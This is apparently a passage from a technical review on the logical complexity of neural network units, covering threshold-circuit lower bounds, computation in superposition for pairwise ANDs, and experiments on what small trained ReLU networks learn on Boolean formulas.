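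Graded signals help more with some functions than with others. The inner product function counts the positions at which two lists of n bits both have a 1, and returns whether the count is odd. Threshold circuits need a number of gates proportional to n to compute it, and ReLU networks need at least about n/log n, so ReLU units reduce the count by at most a factor of about log n. Sigmoid networks can compute it with about √(n log n) units, because they can use the sigmoid's curve to approximate multiplication.

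Krishnan and Mossel give a more extreme example, in which the output is itself a real number. They assign each input a prime pᵢ and ask for the product of √pᵢ over all the inputs that are on. A deep, narrow network can compute this one input at a time. If a is the product so far and M is a large constant, the next value of a is

ReLU(a − M·xᵢ) + ReLU(√pᵢ·a − M·(1 − xᵢ)).

When xᵢ is off, only the left unit fires, and it passes a on unchanged. When xᵢ is on, only the right unit fires, and it multiplies a by √pᵢ. The units' firing formulas are "NOT xᵢ" and "xᵢ", which are as short as possible. But the units' values depend on every earlier input, and the final output can take 2ⁿ different values, one for each combination of inputs.

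A shallow network would have to be enormously wide to do the same. The output of any ReLU network is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if its input is on and all its units are active, and zero otherwise. A network with d layers of width w has about w^d paths, so each of its outputs is the sum of some subset of about w^d fixed numbers. The 2ⁿ target values are linearly independent over the rational numbers, so producing them all this way takes at least 2ⁿ numbers, and w^d must be at least about 2ⁿ. With 1,000 inputs and ten layers, each layer would need around 2¹⁰⁰ units.

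The result holds only for exact outputs. If we want only the leading digits, even a polynomial number of them, the function is in TC0. A threshold circuit can add the logarithms of the factors and then approximate the exponential of the sum.

### How little theorists can rule out

For functions with a yes-or-no output, the known lower bounds on the size of threshold circuits are surprisingly weak. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026, lists the best lower bounds on the number of gates. The table also includes the bounds on wires, and omits logarithmic factors and other lower-order terms.

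| Threshold circuit | Gates needed | Wires needed |
|---|---|---|
| two layers, any weights | n^2.5 | n³ |
| three layers, small weights in the last gate | n^1.5 | n^2.5 |

*Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves the gate bound for two layers, and *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) proves the wire bound. Neither bound implies the other. A gate can have about n wires, so n³ wires guarantee only about n² gates. Both bounds concern functions in E^NP, the class of problems that can be solved in exponential time with instant answers to NP questions. No one has ruled out that two layers with about n³ gates are enough for every problem in that class. Exponential lower bounds are known for two-layer circuits in which one layer has small whole-number weights, and the standard example is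 the inner product function.

Kane and Williams (2015) proved the three-layer bounds in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, for a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. They fix most of the inputs at random, which makes many of the first-layer threshold gates constant and leaves a circuit with few active gates. There are too few circuits of that size to approximate all the functions that function can become when inputs are fixed, so the original circuit must have been larger.

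AI systems proved several long-sought circuit bounds in autumn 2026, but mostly for other kinds of circuits:

- OpenAI found an explicit function that needs more than 2 to the order of √n gates in three layers of AND and OR, a barrier that had stood since Håstad's work. Chukhin soon improved this bound and extended it to any fixed number of layers. Li and Zhong then strengthened Chukhin's result, which raised the exponent for three layers to the order of √(n log n).
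- Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved Valiant's conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes.
- OpenAI showed that circuits of two-input gates must grow faster than the length of a list to check it for repeats. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) verified the step from OpenAI's theorem to ordinary circuits by computer.

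Of these results, the closest to threshold logic is in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026), which builds on theorems proved by Claude and OpenAI. The result applies to circuits of any depth, which may contain a limited number of gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are on, such as majority gates. However, the lower bound is only about m√(log m) gates for m inputs.

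Krishnan and Mossel explain why similar bounds for ReLU networks are hard to prove. Two ReLU units can replace one threshold gate. A proof that some yes-or-no function needs a deep ReLU network of polynomial width and precision would therefore also prove that it needs a deep threshold circuit. If the required depth grew with n, the proof would put the function outside TC0, which is a long-standing open problem.

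### Worst cases and trained networks

None of these bounds gives the length of a formula for a particular trained unit. A lower bound shows that some function, usually one constructed for the purpose, needs many gates as n grows. Language models may not compute that function or anything like it. Most of the bounds also hold only if the answer must be right on every input, or on clearly more than half of all inputs counted equally. A trained network only has to do well on the data it receives, where most combinations of features never occur.

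Training might never produce a unit that needs weights as large as 2^Θ(n log n), and limited precision makes such units hard to represent. But small weights don't guarantee a short formula, since majority has the smallest possible weights and one of the longest DNFs.

Upper bounds are no more informative about a particular unit. Even if a theorem guarantees that every threshold function has a low-weight approximation, that approximation may not have a short logical form and may be inaccurate on sparse inputs. If a unit's weights are known, a researcher can directly count the terms needed to cover, say, 95% of its firing on real text. That number also depends on which features are available as letters. A rule about French text needs one letter if the dictionary has a single "French" feature, but it becomes an OR of fifty letters if the dictionary splits French into fifty narrower features.

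## How can a few units compute many logical combinations at once?

A layer can compute many more logical combinations than it has units if it spreads each combination over many units and uses each unit for many combinations. Researchers call this computation in superposition. Unlike ordinary superposition, which only stores existing features, it produces new ones. Counting the terms in each unit's formula doesn't account for this sharing, because it assumes that every unit has its own piece of logic.

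*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called universal AND. The input consists of m features, each on or off, with at most s on at once. The layer must compute the AND of every pair with far fewer units than there are pairs. The obvious solution uses one unit per pair, such as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for the first two features, so 10,000 features would require 49,995,000 units.

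### What counts as computing an AND

If there are fewer units than pairs, most ANDs cannot have a unit to themselves. Hänni and colleagues look for them in readouts instead. A readout is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, plus a constant. A layer ε-linearly represents a feature f if some readout r satisfies

|r(x) − f(x)| < ε

on every allowed input x, where f(x) is 0 or 1.

An error of 1/4 is possible without any ReLU units. The sum (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 on the four rows of the truth table, so it always differs from AND by 1/4. No other weighted sum of the two inputs does better. Its values on rows 00 and 11 must have the same total as its values on 01 and 10, but AND's values total 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second, so the four errors add up to at least 1 and the largest is at least 1/4. A layer's ReLU units therefore improve on a weighted sum only if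 ε is below 1/4.

A network can keep computing with inexact readouts if their errors are bounded. Suppose the readouts u and v are each within ε of a feature. Then ReLU(u + v − 1) is within 2ε of the AND of the two features, because u + v is off by at most 2ε and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Similarly, ReLU(u + v) − ReLU(u + v − 1) is within 2ε of their OR. The error can double at each step, but a network can limit it by rounding the values before it grows too large.

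Linear separability is a weaker condition. It requires only that the readout be higher whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off, and the gap can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues state that sometimes no ReLU layer can make the AND of two separable features separable. Their example is a point (u, v) in a square, where one feature is true when u is positive and the other is true when v is positive. They argue that a layer would need an infinitely steep slope at the boundary.

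That argument shows only that a ReLU layer cannot bring the readout close to 0 on one side of the boundary and close to 1 on the other. The AND in this example is still separable, because the smaller of u and v is positive exactly when both are, and the layer can compute it as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v). The original claim that the AND is not separable becomes true if the second feature also counts as on when v is exactly zero, but only because of points on the boundary. The small gap is the practical problem. If a readout is 0.001 when a feature is on and −0.001 when it is off, the next layer has to multiply it by 500 to produce a gap of 1, which also multiplies any interference by 500.

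### Random subsets and averages

The construction starts by giving each unit a random subset of the features, including each feature independently with probability p. The unit has weight 1 on the features in its subset, weight 0 on all others, and a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of features in its subset that are on, minus 1, or zero if none are on. Its output is positive exactly when at least two of them are on.

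We read "a AND b" by averaging the outputs of all units whose subsets contain both a and b. A layer of d units has about dp² of these. For each one, let T be the number of other features in its subset that are on.

| State of a and b | Output of a unit that reads both | Average error with s features on |
|---|---|---|
| both on | 1 + T | (s − 2)p |
| one on | T | (s − 1)p |
| neither on | max(0, T − 1) | about s(s − 1)p²/2 |

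If T were always zero, the readout would be exactly "a AND b". Suppose ten units read both a and b, and one of them also reads c. When only a and c are on, that unit outputs 1 and the other nine output 0, so the readout is 0.1 instead of 0. When a, b and c are all on, the readout is 1.1 instead of 1. Interference can only raise the readout, and it is worst when exactly one of a and b is on.

A smaller p reduces interference, but it also means fewer units read each pair. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, so about log⁴m units read each pair, and only a small share of those units also read any given third feature. For a fixed s, they bound the error by a constant times log⁴m/√d. A width of order log⁸m/ε² is therefore enough to keep the error to ε, while the number of pairs grows like m².

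This result is about very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, so with a constant factor of 1, the formula gives five times as many units as there are pairs of features.

The logarithms may be an artefact of the proof, but the factor 1/ε² is not. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on the interference between linear readouts. If there are F features in d dimensions and each readout gives 1 for its own feature, its squared response to the other features is, on average over all readouts, at least

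(F − d)/(d(F − 1)),

which is about 1/d when F is much larger than d. We can apply this to universal AND by treating the layer's activations on each input with two features on as the direction for that pair. Some readout must then respond to a wrong pair with a value of about 1/√d or more, whatever the layer's weights are. An error of ε therefore requires roughly 1/ε² units.

### Two layers in numbers

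The table applies the construction to two layers, with three features on at a time. The smaller layer has the dimensions that *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) used for networks trained on this task, though those networks learned a different circuit. Each readout is the mean over random choices of subsets, plus or minus one standard deviation, for a pair with the typical number of units.

| | Smaller layer | Larger layer |
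|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 10,000 |
| Units | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| p | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 49,995,000 |
| Units that read a given pair | 10 | 40 |
| Readout, both on | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.02 |
| Readout, one on | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Readout, neither on | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |

The larger layer computes about 500 ANDs per unit, with typical errors of a few hundredths. The smaller one computes five per unit and is much less reliable. When three features are on, three pairs are true and 291 pairs have exactly one feature on. If we count a readout above 1/2 as true, about 2% of those 291 pairs are wrongly counted as true, averaged over the random choice of subsets. That is about six false positives for three correct answers.

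Interference never lowers a readout, so moving the threshold to just below 1 removes almost all of these errors. For a pair with ten units, the chance of a false alarm falls to about seven in a million. The smaller layer therefore separates most ANDs very well, even though it represents them with a large ε.

Random subsets also leave some pairs with too few units. In the smaller layer, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs have three units or fewer, and there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one pair has none. The logarithmic factors in the theorem prevent this by giving every pair enough units.

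Adding units without changing p would not remove the interference. Newgas estimates that the variance of a readout is proportional to s·p(1 − p)/(dp²), so doubling d halves it, but the average error when one feature of the pair is on remains (s − 1)p. The larger layer does better mainly because it has enough units to use a smaller p.

The same method extends to ANDs of k features. Each unit gets a bias of −(k − 1), and the readout averages the units that read all k features. Only about dpᵏ units read all k, so p must be larger, and the error shrinks only as d^(−1/k), ignoring logarithmic factors. Any Boolean function of a few features can be written as a weighted sum of these ANDs. For example, x₁ XOR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), so a readout with access to the features and their ANDs can compute XOR, although no single unit can.

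### Inputs in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input. If the features reach the layer in superposition, a unit can read each of them only approximately.

Suppose the input space has d dimensions, the same as the number of units, and the features' directions are random. Reading one feature then picks up an error of about √(s/d) from the others. A unit with pm features in its subset adds up pm such errors, which partly cancel, leaving a total error of about √(pm)·√(s/d). With p close to 1/√d, this total is about √(ms)/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is larger than about (ms)^(2/3).

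Hänni and colleagues give this exponent in their abstract, where they say that about m^(2/3) units are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. However, their Theorem 2 and its formal version in the appendix give √m/ε², which Shi and colleagues repeat. For a million features, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000 units before logarithmic factors. The appendix derives the smaller rate from a general theorem in which m is the number of ANDs to be computed, not the number of input features. It is not clear how √m follows for all pairs, so 2/3 is the safer exponent for this construction.

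It also appears in their result on deep networks, where errors would otherwise build up. After each layer of ANDs, a correction layer writes every active feature as a pattern of +1s and −1s on a small random set of units. It then rounds the values to whole numbers with a staircase function made of ReLUs, which removes any error below 1/3. This lets a network with about m^(2/3)s² units per layer simulate a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer, using two layers for each circuit layer. The circuit's depth can be up to polynomial in m, but at most s gates may be on in any layer. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet this limit, and Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

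### Layers with random weights

A layer with random weights can support these readouts without any design or training. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and its biases are zero, it ε-linearly represents the AND of every pair with high probability, at a width of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The readout for a and b adds the outputs of units whose weights on a and b have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the other units, and rescales the result. If either input is off, its weight has no effect on a unit's output. The sign of that weight is random, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average.

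If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the added units and partly cancel in the subtracted ones, so the added units' pre-activations are more spread out. Because the ReLU cuts off negative values, a wider spread means a higher average output, so the difference between the two groups is positive.

With exactly two features on, readouts from a random layer of 1,000 units have a typical error of about 0.13. The right scale depends on how many features are on, because additional features shrink the difference between the two groups. The appendix handles this by assuming that all input vectors have nearly the same length, or by adding layers that equalise their lengths.

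This result also improves on both exponents for inputs in superposition. When exactly s features are on, a random layer with d units can handle a number of features equal to any fixed power of d, with an error of about 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. A unit with random weights acts on the whole input vector at once, so it doesn't have to sum hundreds of noisy estimates of individual features. Summing those estimates limits the subset construction to about d^(3/2) features.

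### Computing a chosen list of ANDs

A network usually needs particular logical combinations, in a form that later layers can use. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) therefore studies networks that must compute any given ordered list of N pairwise ANDs, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

The lower bound on the number of units comes from counting. There are N! ways to order N different ANDs, and each requires different behaviour from the network, so the parameters need at least log₂(N!) bits to distinguish them. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If the network stores them in one square weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, the matrix needs about 1,520 rows, and therefore about 1,520 units. Since log₂(N!) grows like N log N, the number of units must grow at least like √(N log N) when the number of layers and the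 number of bits per parameter are fixed.

The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed share, less than half, of the test inputs. Shi and colleagues note that each test input turns on exactly one of the listed pairs. If the test used all inputs with two features on, a network that always answered "false" could score well. The bound also depends on the order of the outputs. When Adler and Shavit ignore that order and allow errors, their bound falls to a number of bits proportional to N.

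Their construction comes close to the lower bound, using about √N·log N units and N·log²N parameters in a constant number of layers. Its answers are exact when at most two features are on. Each AND on the list gets its own random set of units, called an output channel. The network sends both inputs of the AND to that set, and a bias of −1 lets a unit fire only when both are on. The network then averages over the set and removes the remaining noise with a threshold.

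Hänni and colleagues assign each feature one random set of units, which it uses for every AND it appears in. Adler and Shavit call these sets input channels. They suit features that appear in many ANDs, because a separate set for each AND would spread the feature's signal over too many units. Features that appear in only a few ANDs are better suited to output channels, which give each AND its own set. Adler and Shavit set the threshold between common and rare features at N^(1/4) ANDs per feature, and treat pairs of common features, pairs of rare features and mixed pairs separately.

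Allowing v active features instead of two multiplies the width by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten active features, this factor is more than 10,000 before multiplying by log m.

### How the published bounds fit together

Universal AND has N = m(m − 1)/2 outputs, so a width of √N is roughly 0.7m. The constructions for universal AND need far fewer units than that, which seems to contradict the lower bound.

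| Task | Units, ignoring logarithms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | 1/ε² | within ε on all s-sparse inputs |
| All pairs, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3) or √m | within ε on all s-sparse inputs |
| Any ordered list of N ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | √N | exact with at most two features on |
| Lower bound for any ordered list (Adler and Shavit) | √N | some errors allowed |

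Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between the Universal AND result and Adler and Shavit's result to the tasks. Universal AND is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to record a choice between tasks, whereas Adler and Shavit require a network that can be set to compute any list. Shi and colleagues reject the explanation that approximate answers are easier to compute than exact ones, because any readout with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a threshold at 1/2.

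The subset construction saves units by making every AND available and leaving a later layer to select the ones it needs. The weights that read "a AND b" from the universal-AND layer have to specify that pair, and the widths in the first two rows of the table don't count these weights.

The number of ReLU units and the number of dimensions are also separate resources. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give each AND its own threshold unit and ask how many dimensions the stored features need. When s of the m features are on and log s is small compared with log m, they need between 2 and 16 times s·log m dimensions. The constant depends on the units' bias, and on whether the expected number of errors must approach zero or only the probability of any error. For a million features with ten on, their formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions. But with one unit per pair,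 computing the AND of every pair would take half a trillion units.

### Formulas for units and formulas for readouts

In that last design, each unit has a short and useful formula, such as "a AND b", but the network needs one unit per formula. Computation in superposition does not keep this one-to-one match between units and useful formulas.

In the larger layer above, a typical unit reads about 200 of the 10,000 features. Its firing formula is "at least two of these 200 are on", which is correct on every 0/1 input. As a DNF, the formula has 19,900 terms, one for each pair of the 200 features. If the unit fires, we learn that at least one of these pairs is on, but not which. The units' formulas differ only in which features the random draw included, so we could not learn what the layer is for even from a complete list of 100,000 correct formulas.

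The useful formula "a AND b" describes a weighted sum of about 40 units, and only approximately, when inputs are sparse. With three features on, the error is a few hundredths. If a is on with 49 features other than b, the average readout is 49 × 0.02 = 0.98, which falsely indicates that a and b are both on. Each unit's own formula is still exact on that input.

Switching off one unit does not reveal the useful formula either, because it lowers the readout of a true AND by only about 1/40, and does so for all 19,900 pairs whose AND the unit helps compute. A researcher would see a slight loss of accuracy on thousands of unrelated combinations.

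A later unit can combine readouts, because a sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. If it adds the readout for a AND b to the readout for c AND d, with a bias of −1/2, it fires on "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)" as long as interference is low. No single unit that reads a, b, c and d directly can fire on exactly these inputs. The later unit's formula is short when written in terms of the readouts, but in terms of the first layer's units it is a sum over about 80 activations.

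A readout for "a AND b" can exist even if the network does not use it. A random layer supports readouts for every pair before training, when no later unit has learned to use them. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a successful linear probe, a readout fitted to labelled examples, may detect a combination that later computation does not use. They suggest that this could explain why probes can find the XOR of arbitrary features in language models. To show that the network uses "a AND b", a researcher has to change the value of its readout, change the other readouts as little as possible, and check whether later units respond.

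## What do small trained networks learn on logical tasks?

Theorists chose the weights in the previous section's constructions by hand or drew them at random. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, and it may arrive at a different solution. Researchers can check by training small networks on formulas they picked, so that they know the correct logic and can look for it in the weights.

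### Codes in the weights

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 on/off inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units, and a single output. The target formula was an OR of eight two-input ANDs, with every input in exactly one AND. Each of the 30,000 training examples had two to six inputs on, and the formula was true for about half of the examples.

The trained network spread each AND over several units, although eight units, one per AND, would have been enough. Adler and colleagues saw this when they put the two inputs of each AND next to each other and looked only at units with a positive weight to the output. In those units, the two inputs had nearly identical weights. The units with positive weights on both inputs form the AND's "feature channel code". For example, the code for x₃ AND x₁₁ was units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and that for x₉ AND x₁₃ was units 0, 6, 8 and 14.

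Because codes overlap, one unit's activity is not enough to tell which AND is true. Unit 4 belonged to four codes, and it responded about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which come from different ANDs, as to x₃ and x₁₁, which come from the same one. The output can still separate the two cases, because x₃ and x₄ share only units 0 and 4, while x₃ and x₁₁ share six. Adler and Shavit used the same principle in their hand-built networks but left open whether networks would learn it through training.

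When a unit with a negative output weight fires, it lowers the output, which counts as evidence that the formula is false. In these units, the two inputs of an AND tend to have weights of opposite sign, as in ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁), which fires when x₃ is on and x₁₁ is off. Adler and colleagues describe these units as essentially computing XOR. Strictly, each unit computes an AND-NOT for a given pair, and XOR appears only in the sum of units with opposite input signs, such as ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁) + ReLU(x₁₁ − x₃).

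The pattern is regular enough for a method to recover the formula from the first layer's weights alone. The method takes the absolute value of every weight, then pairs each input with the one whose weights across the layer correlate most strongly with its own. Adler and colleagues tested it on a range of layer sizes, with ten random formulas for each setting. Whenever the network had enough training data to do well on new inputs, the method found nearly all the pairs. There are 2,027,025 ways to pair up 16 inputs, so luck cannot explain this result. The method outputs only pairs, so a researcher must already know that the formula is an OR of two-input ANDs.

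### Soft Boolean logic

The units in a code use soft Boolean logic. An exact AND computes ReLU(x + y − 1), while these units compute something like ReLU(x + y − b), where x and y are real-valued and b is a constant set by training. If x contributes u when on and y contributes v, the unit fires only when both are on, provided that max(u, v) ≤ b < u + v.

A smaller b lets the unit fire on one input alone, though more weakly, and at the extreme, a b close to zero gives a soft OR. In ten training runs on each task, the average bias of units with positive output weights was −0.61 for the ANDs and 0.008 for an OR of all 16 inputs. The bias clearly separated the two kinds of gate, although the AND biases tended to be smaller in magnitude than the exact gate requires.

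This can make the firing reading misleading. If both weights are 1 and b is 0.61, the unit outputs 0.39 when one input is on and 1.39 when both are. Its firing pattern is OR, but AND describes its output values better. If all four rows count equally, AND leaves 14% of the unit's squared output unexplained, and OR leaves 30%. Later weights can cancel or outweigh the small outputs, so the network can compute AND even though this unit also fires when only one input is on.

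Adler and colleagues then trained networks on the opposite kind of formula, an AND of ORs, called conjunctive normal form (CNF). Most hidden units computed ReLU(b − x − y), which corresponds to "neither x nor y", and had negative weights to the output. The networks had learned a logically equivalent rule, that the formula is true unless both inputs to some OR are off. The researchers had expected the hidden units to compute the ORs and the output to combine them.

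The two-value theorem suggests one reason, since a single ReLU unit can equal "neither" but not OR. The training data may be another reason. Each input was on three quarters of the time, so both inputs of a pair were off only one time in 16, and the answer depended on whether they were.

### When the formula outgrows the layer

To see how the codes fail, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on ORs of four-input ANDs. They increased the number of ANDs from 2 to 64 and averaged the results over ten random formulas at each step. Half of the training inputs were near misses, in which three of the four inputs of a chosen AND were on and the formula was false.

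The size of an AND's code is the number of hidden units with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of the AND's inputs. With 64 hidden units and four ANDs, the average code had 14 units, compared with about two if the signs were random. The codes shrank as the formula grew. Training errors began when the average code fell below about two units, which happened when there were roughly as many ANDs as hidden units.

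A short calculation accounts for that point. About half of the hidden units had positive output weights. Each of these units had about 16 positive input weights, which is room for four ANDs that share no inputs. (If all its weights were positive, the unit could not separate four inputs from one AND from four inputs of different ANDs.) With j hidden units and k ANDs, this leaves room for about

(j/2) × 4 / k = 2j/k

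units per code, which is 2 when k = j. The match between ANDs and hidden units is therefore partly a result of using 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, the same calculation would put the limit at twice as many ANDs as units.

The calculation is also only a rough guide, because ANDs can share inputs. At 64 ANDs, it allows j/32 units per code, which is the average that random signs give. With more than 64 ANDs, random signs would give more units per code on average than the calculation allows.

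Adler and colleagues conclude that the network has no "Plan B" once codes stop fitting. Their evidence supports this for networks trained the way they trained them, but it doesn't show that a layer of that size can't compute the longer formulas. They also note that these networks do not really compute in superposition, because errors begin as soon as the ANDs outnumber the units. A test with several outputs fits the same limit. With 32 hidden units, networks that computed two formulas of eight ANDs each got both answers right on 97.3% of new inputs, and those that computed three got all the answers right on 95.1%. With four formulas, or 32 ANDs in total, error rates rose to around a third.

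The positive codes are also only part of the computation. The units with negative output weights often had a pattern like

ReLU(2p − q − r − t + 1),

which is silent when all four inputs are on and fires when p is on but one of the others is missing. In a network with 32 units and four ANDs, the positive codes had stopped growing by the end of the second pass through the training data, while the error was still around 55%. It disappeared only after the negative units had settled into the pattern above. A researcher who read the positive codes at the earlier point could have found the right formula in a network that could not yet compute it.

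Adler and colleagues tested how well a decoder that used only a network's positive units and their codes could determine whether a string of 128 bits contains four 1s in a row, a task inspired by vision. The decoder had a false-positive rate of 6.8% and a false-negative rate of 7.7%, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the full network. But it identified the exact locations of all runs of four in 83% of cases, even though the network's training labels indicated only whether a string contained such a run.

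### A dense circuit for every AND

Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task from the previous section. The main network had 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU units. A trained readout layer used those units to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs. Pairs with both inputs off far outnumber the rest, so Newgas weighted the squared errors to give the groups of pairs with no, one and two inputs on equal importance. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

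The theoretical construction connects each unit to a small random subset of the inputs, but the trained units had substantial weights on every input. Each unit's weights clustered around one positive and one negative value, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any two inputs a and b, the signs of their weights divide the units into four groups. The table uses the typical weights and a bias of 0.05, and leaves out all other inputs.

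| Signs of weights on a, b | Share of units | Neither on | Only a | Only b | Both | Fires when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | always |
| +, − | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | NOT b |
| −, + | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | NOT a |
| −, − | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |

No single group computes "a AND b". The readout adds the average outputs of the groups with equal signs, subtracts those of the groups with opposite signs, and multiplies the result by four. This gives 1 when a and b are both true and 0 otherwise. Other combinations of the four groups give any other truth table for a and b, including XOR, though Newgas finds that XOR requires larger readout weights than reading a single input does.

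Other active inputs add noise, but the added and subtracted groups still cancel on average when a or b is off. If b is off, its weight has no effect, so the groups (+, +) and (+, −) have the same average output, and so do (−, +) and (−, −). The same argument applies if a is off. The groups leave a positive remainder on average only when both a and b are on.

With the typical weights and exactly three inputs on, each unit has an exact value reading. If all three active inputs have positive weights, the pre-activation is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. If any of them has a negative weight, it is at most 0.2 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0. The unit therefore equals 0.35 times the formula "none of the unit's roughly 25 negative-weight inputs is on". Real units would match this only approximately, because their weights vary around the typical values. The reading also fails with four inputs on, when a unit with three positive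 inputs and one negative one outputs 0.1. Even where the formula is exact, it doesn't describe the ANDs that the layer was trained to provide.

The table compares this simplified circuit with the sparse construction at the same size, 1,000 units. It gives means and standard deviations, with the dense circuit's readout rescaled to average 1 when both inputs are on.

| Readout for a AND b | Sparse construction | Dense circuit with typical weights |
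|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| One on | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| Neither on | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.11 |

The dense circuit is noisier when neither input is on, but its errors average to zero, and a cutoff at 1/2 would almost never misclassify a pair. The same cutoff produces several false positives per input in the sparse construction.

Newgas gives an approximate argument for why training tends to produce the dense circuit. With s active inputs and d units, the variance of the dense circuit's readouts is of order s²/d, compared with about s/√d for the sparse construction, ignoring logarithms. The dense circuit therefore has lower variance when few inputs are active, because every unit contributes to every answer and there are more units to average over. Weight decay also favours the dense circuit, because it penalises a few large weights more than many small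 ones. Even in networks with at least one unit per pair, training did not assign each AND its own unit.

The circuit broke down when inputs were less sparse. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks output roughly 0.4(a + b) instead of computing ANDs, especially when the layer was no wider than the number of inputs. This is the best fit to AND of the form c(a + b) under the weighting used in training. In other networks, the first layer's weights barely changed from their random starting values, and almost all the learning happened in the readout.

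When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the network still did quite well. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the two-valued weights improved the loss over random ones only by a constant factor. Newgas does not expect such clean weights outside toy models. The more general finding is that a readout can compute an AND by combining many units that have no individual connection to it.

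### Accurate networks with few two-valued units

Li and colleagues measured how many units in trained networks take at most two values across all 0/1 inputs. They trained ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of random formulas and counted a formula as learned only if the network got every row right. They compared these networks with a stochastic Boolean circuit, a model built from logic gates. The table gives averages over five runs. A unit counts as two-valued if each of its outputs lies within 0.001 of one of two values.

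| Model | Average parameters | Truth tables fully correct | Two-valued units, first hidden layer | Two-valued units, all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as many units as the circuit | 368 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| ReLU, at most as many parameters | 683 | 99.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| ReLU, larger parameter budget | 1,154 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Stochastic Boolean circuit | at least 683 | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

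The ReLU networks were highly accurate even though about four in five of their hidden units had three or more output values. A stricter test, which rounded outputs to six decimal places, gave almost the same rates, so few units narrowly missed having at most two values. The share of units that can usefully be read as logical values may be even lower than one in five, because that count includes units whose output never changes. The accuracy figures measure how well the networks fit tables they had seen in full, not how well they predict unseen rows.

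Some formula over the original inputs matches a unit's firing pattern exactly, whatever layer the unit is in and however many positive values it takes. Two-valuedness tests only the value reading, so Li and colleagues go too far when they argue that the low rates cast doubt on the networks' reasoning.

A network can fail the test even when it computes logic perfectly. In the two-unit OR from earlier, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the first unit takes four values when there are three inputs, and the second takes three. The low rates still show that most units pass on more than a yes or no. Testing whether later units depend on the extra information requires changing the units' values and watching the output.

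In a second test, Li and colleagues turned each unit into a yes-or-no function and looked for a matching two-input gate or single input. Almost half of the first-layer units matched one perfectly, but this doesn't show that they fire like those gates, because the rule counts a unit as "on" whenever its output is at least as high as when all inputs are off. A ReLU unit that is silent with all inputs off can never have a lower output, so the rule makes it constantly true. Even ReLU(a + b − 1), an exact AND, would be labeled "always true", and that label dominated the matches across the layers. A cutoff just above zero would have tested whether the units fire like gates.

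### Networks that are logical by design

The stochastic Boolean circuit avoids the problem by using only logic gates. Each gate has two inputs and can be any of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible inputs and gates and computes with weighted averages of them, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities. After training, it keeps the most probable choices, leaving an ordinary circuit that a researcher can write as a formula. This final circuit can give different outputs from the averaged one unless the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so training gradually moves them toward those values.

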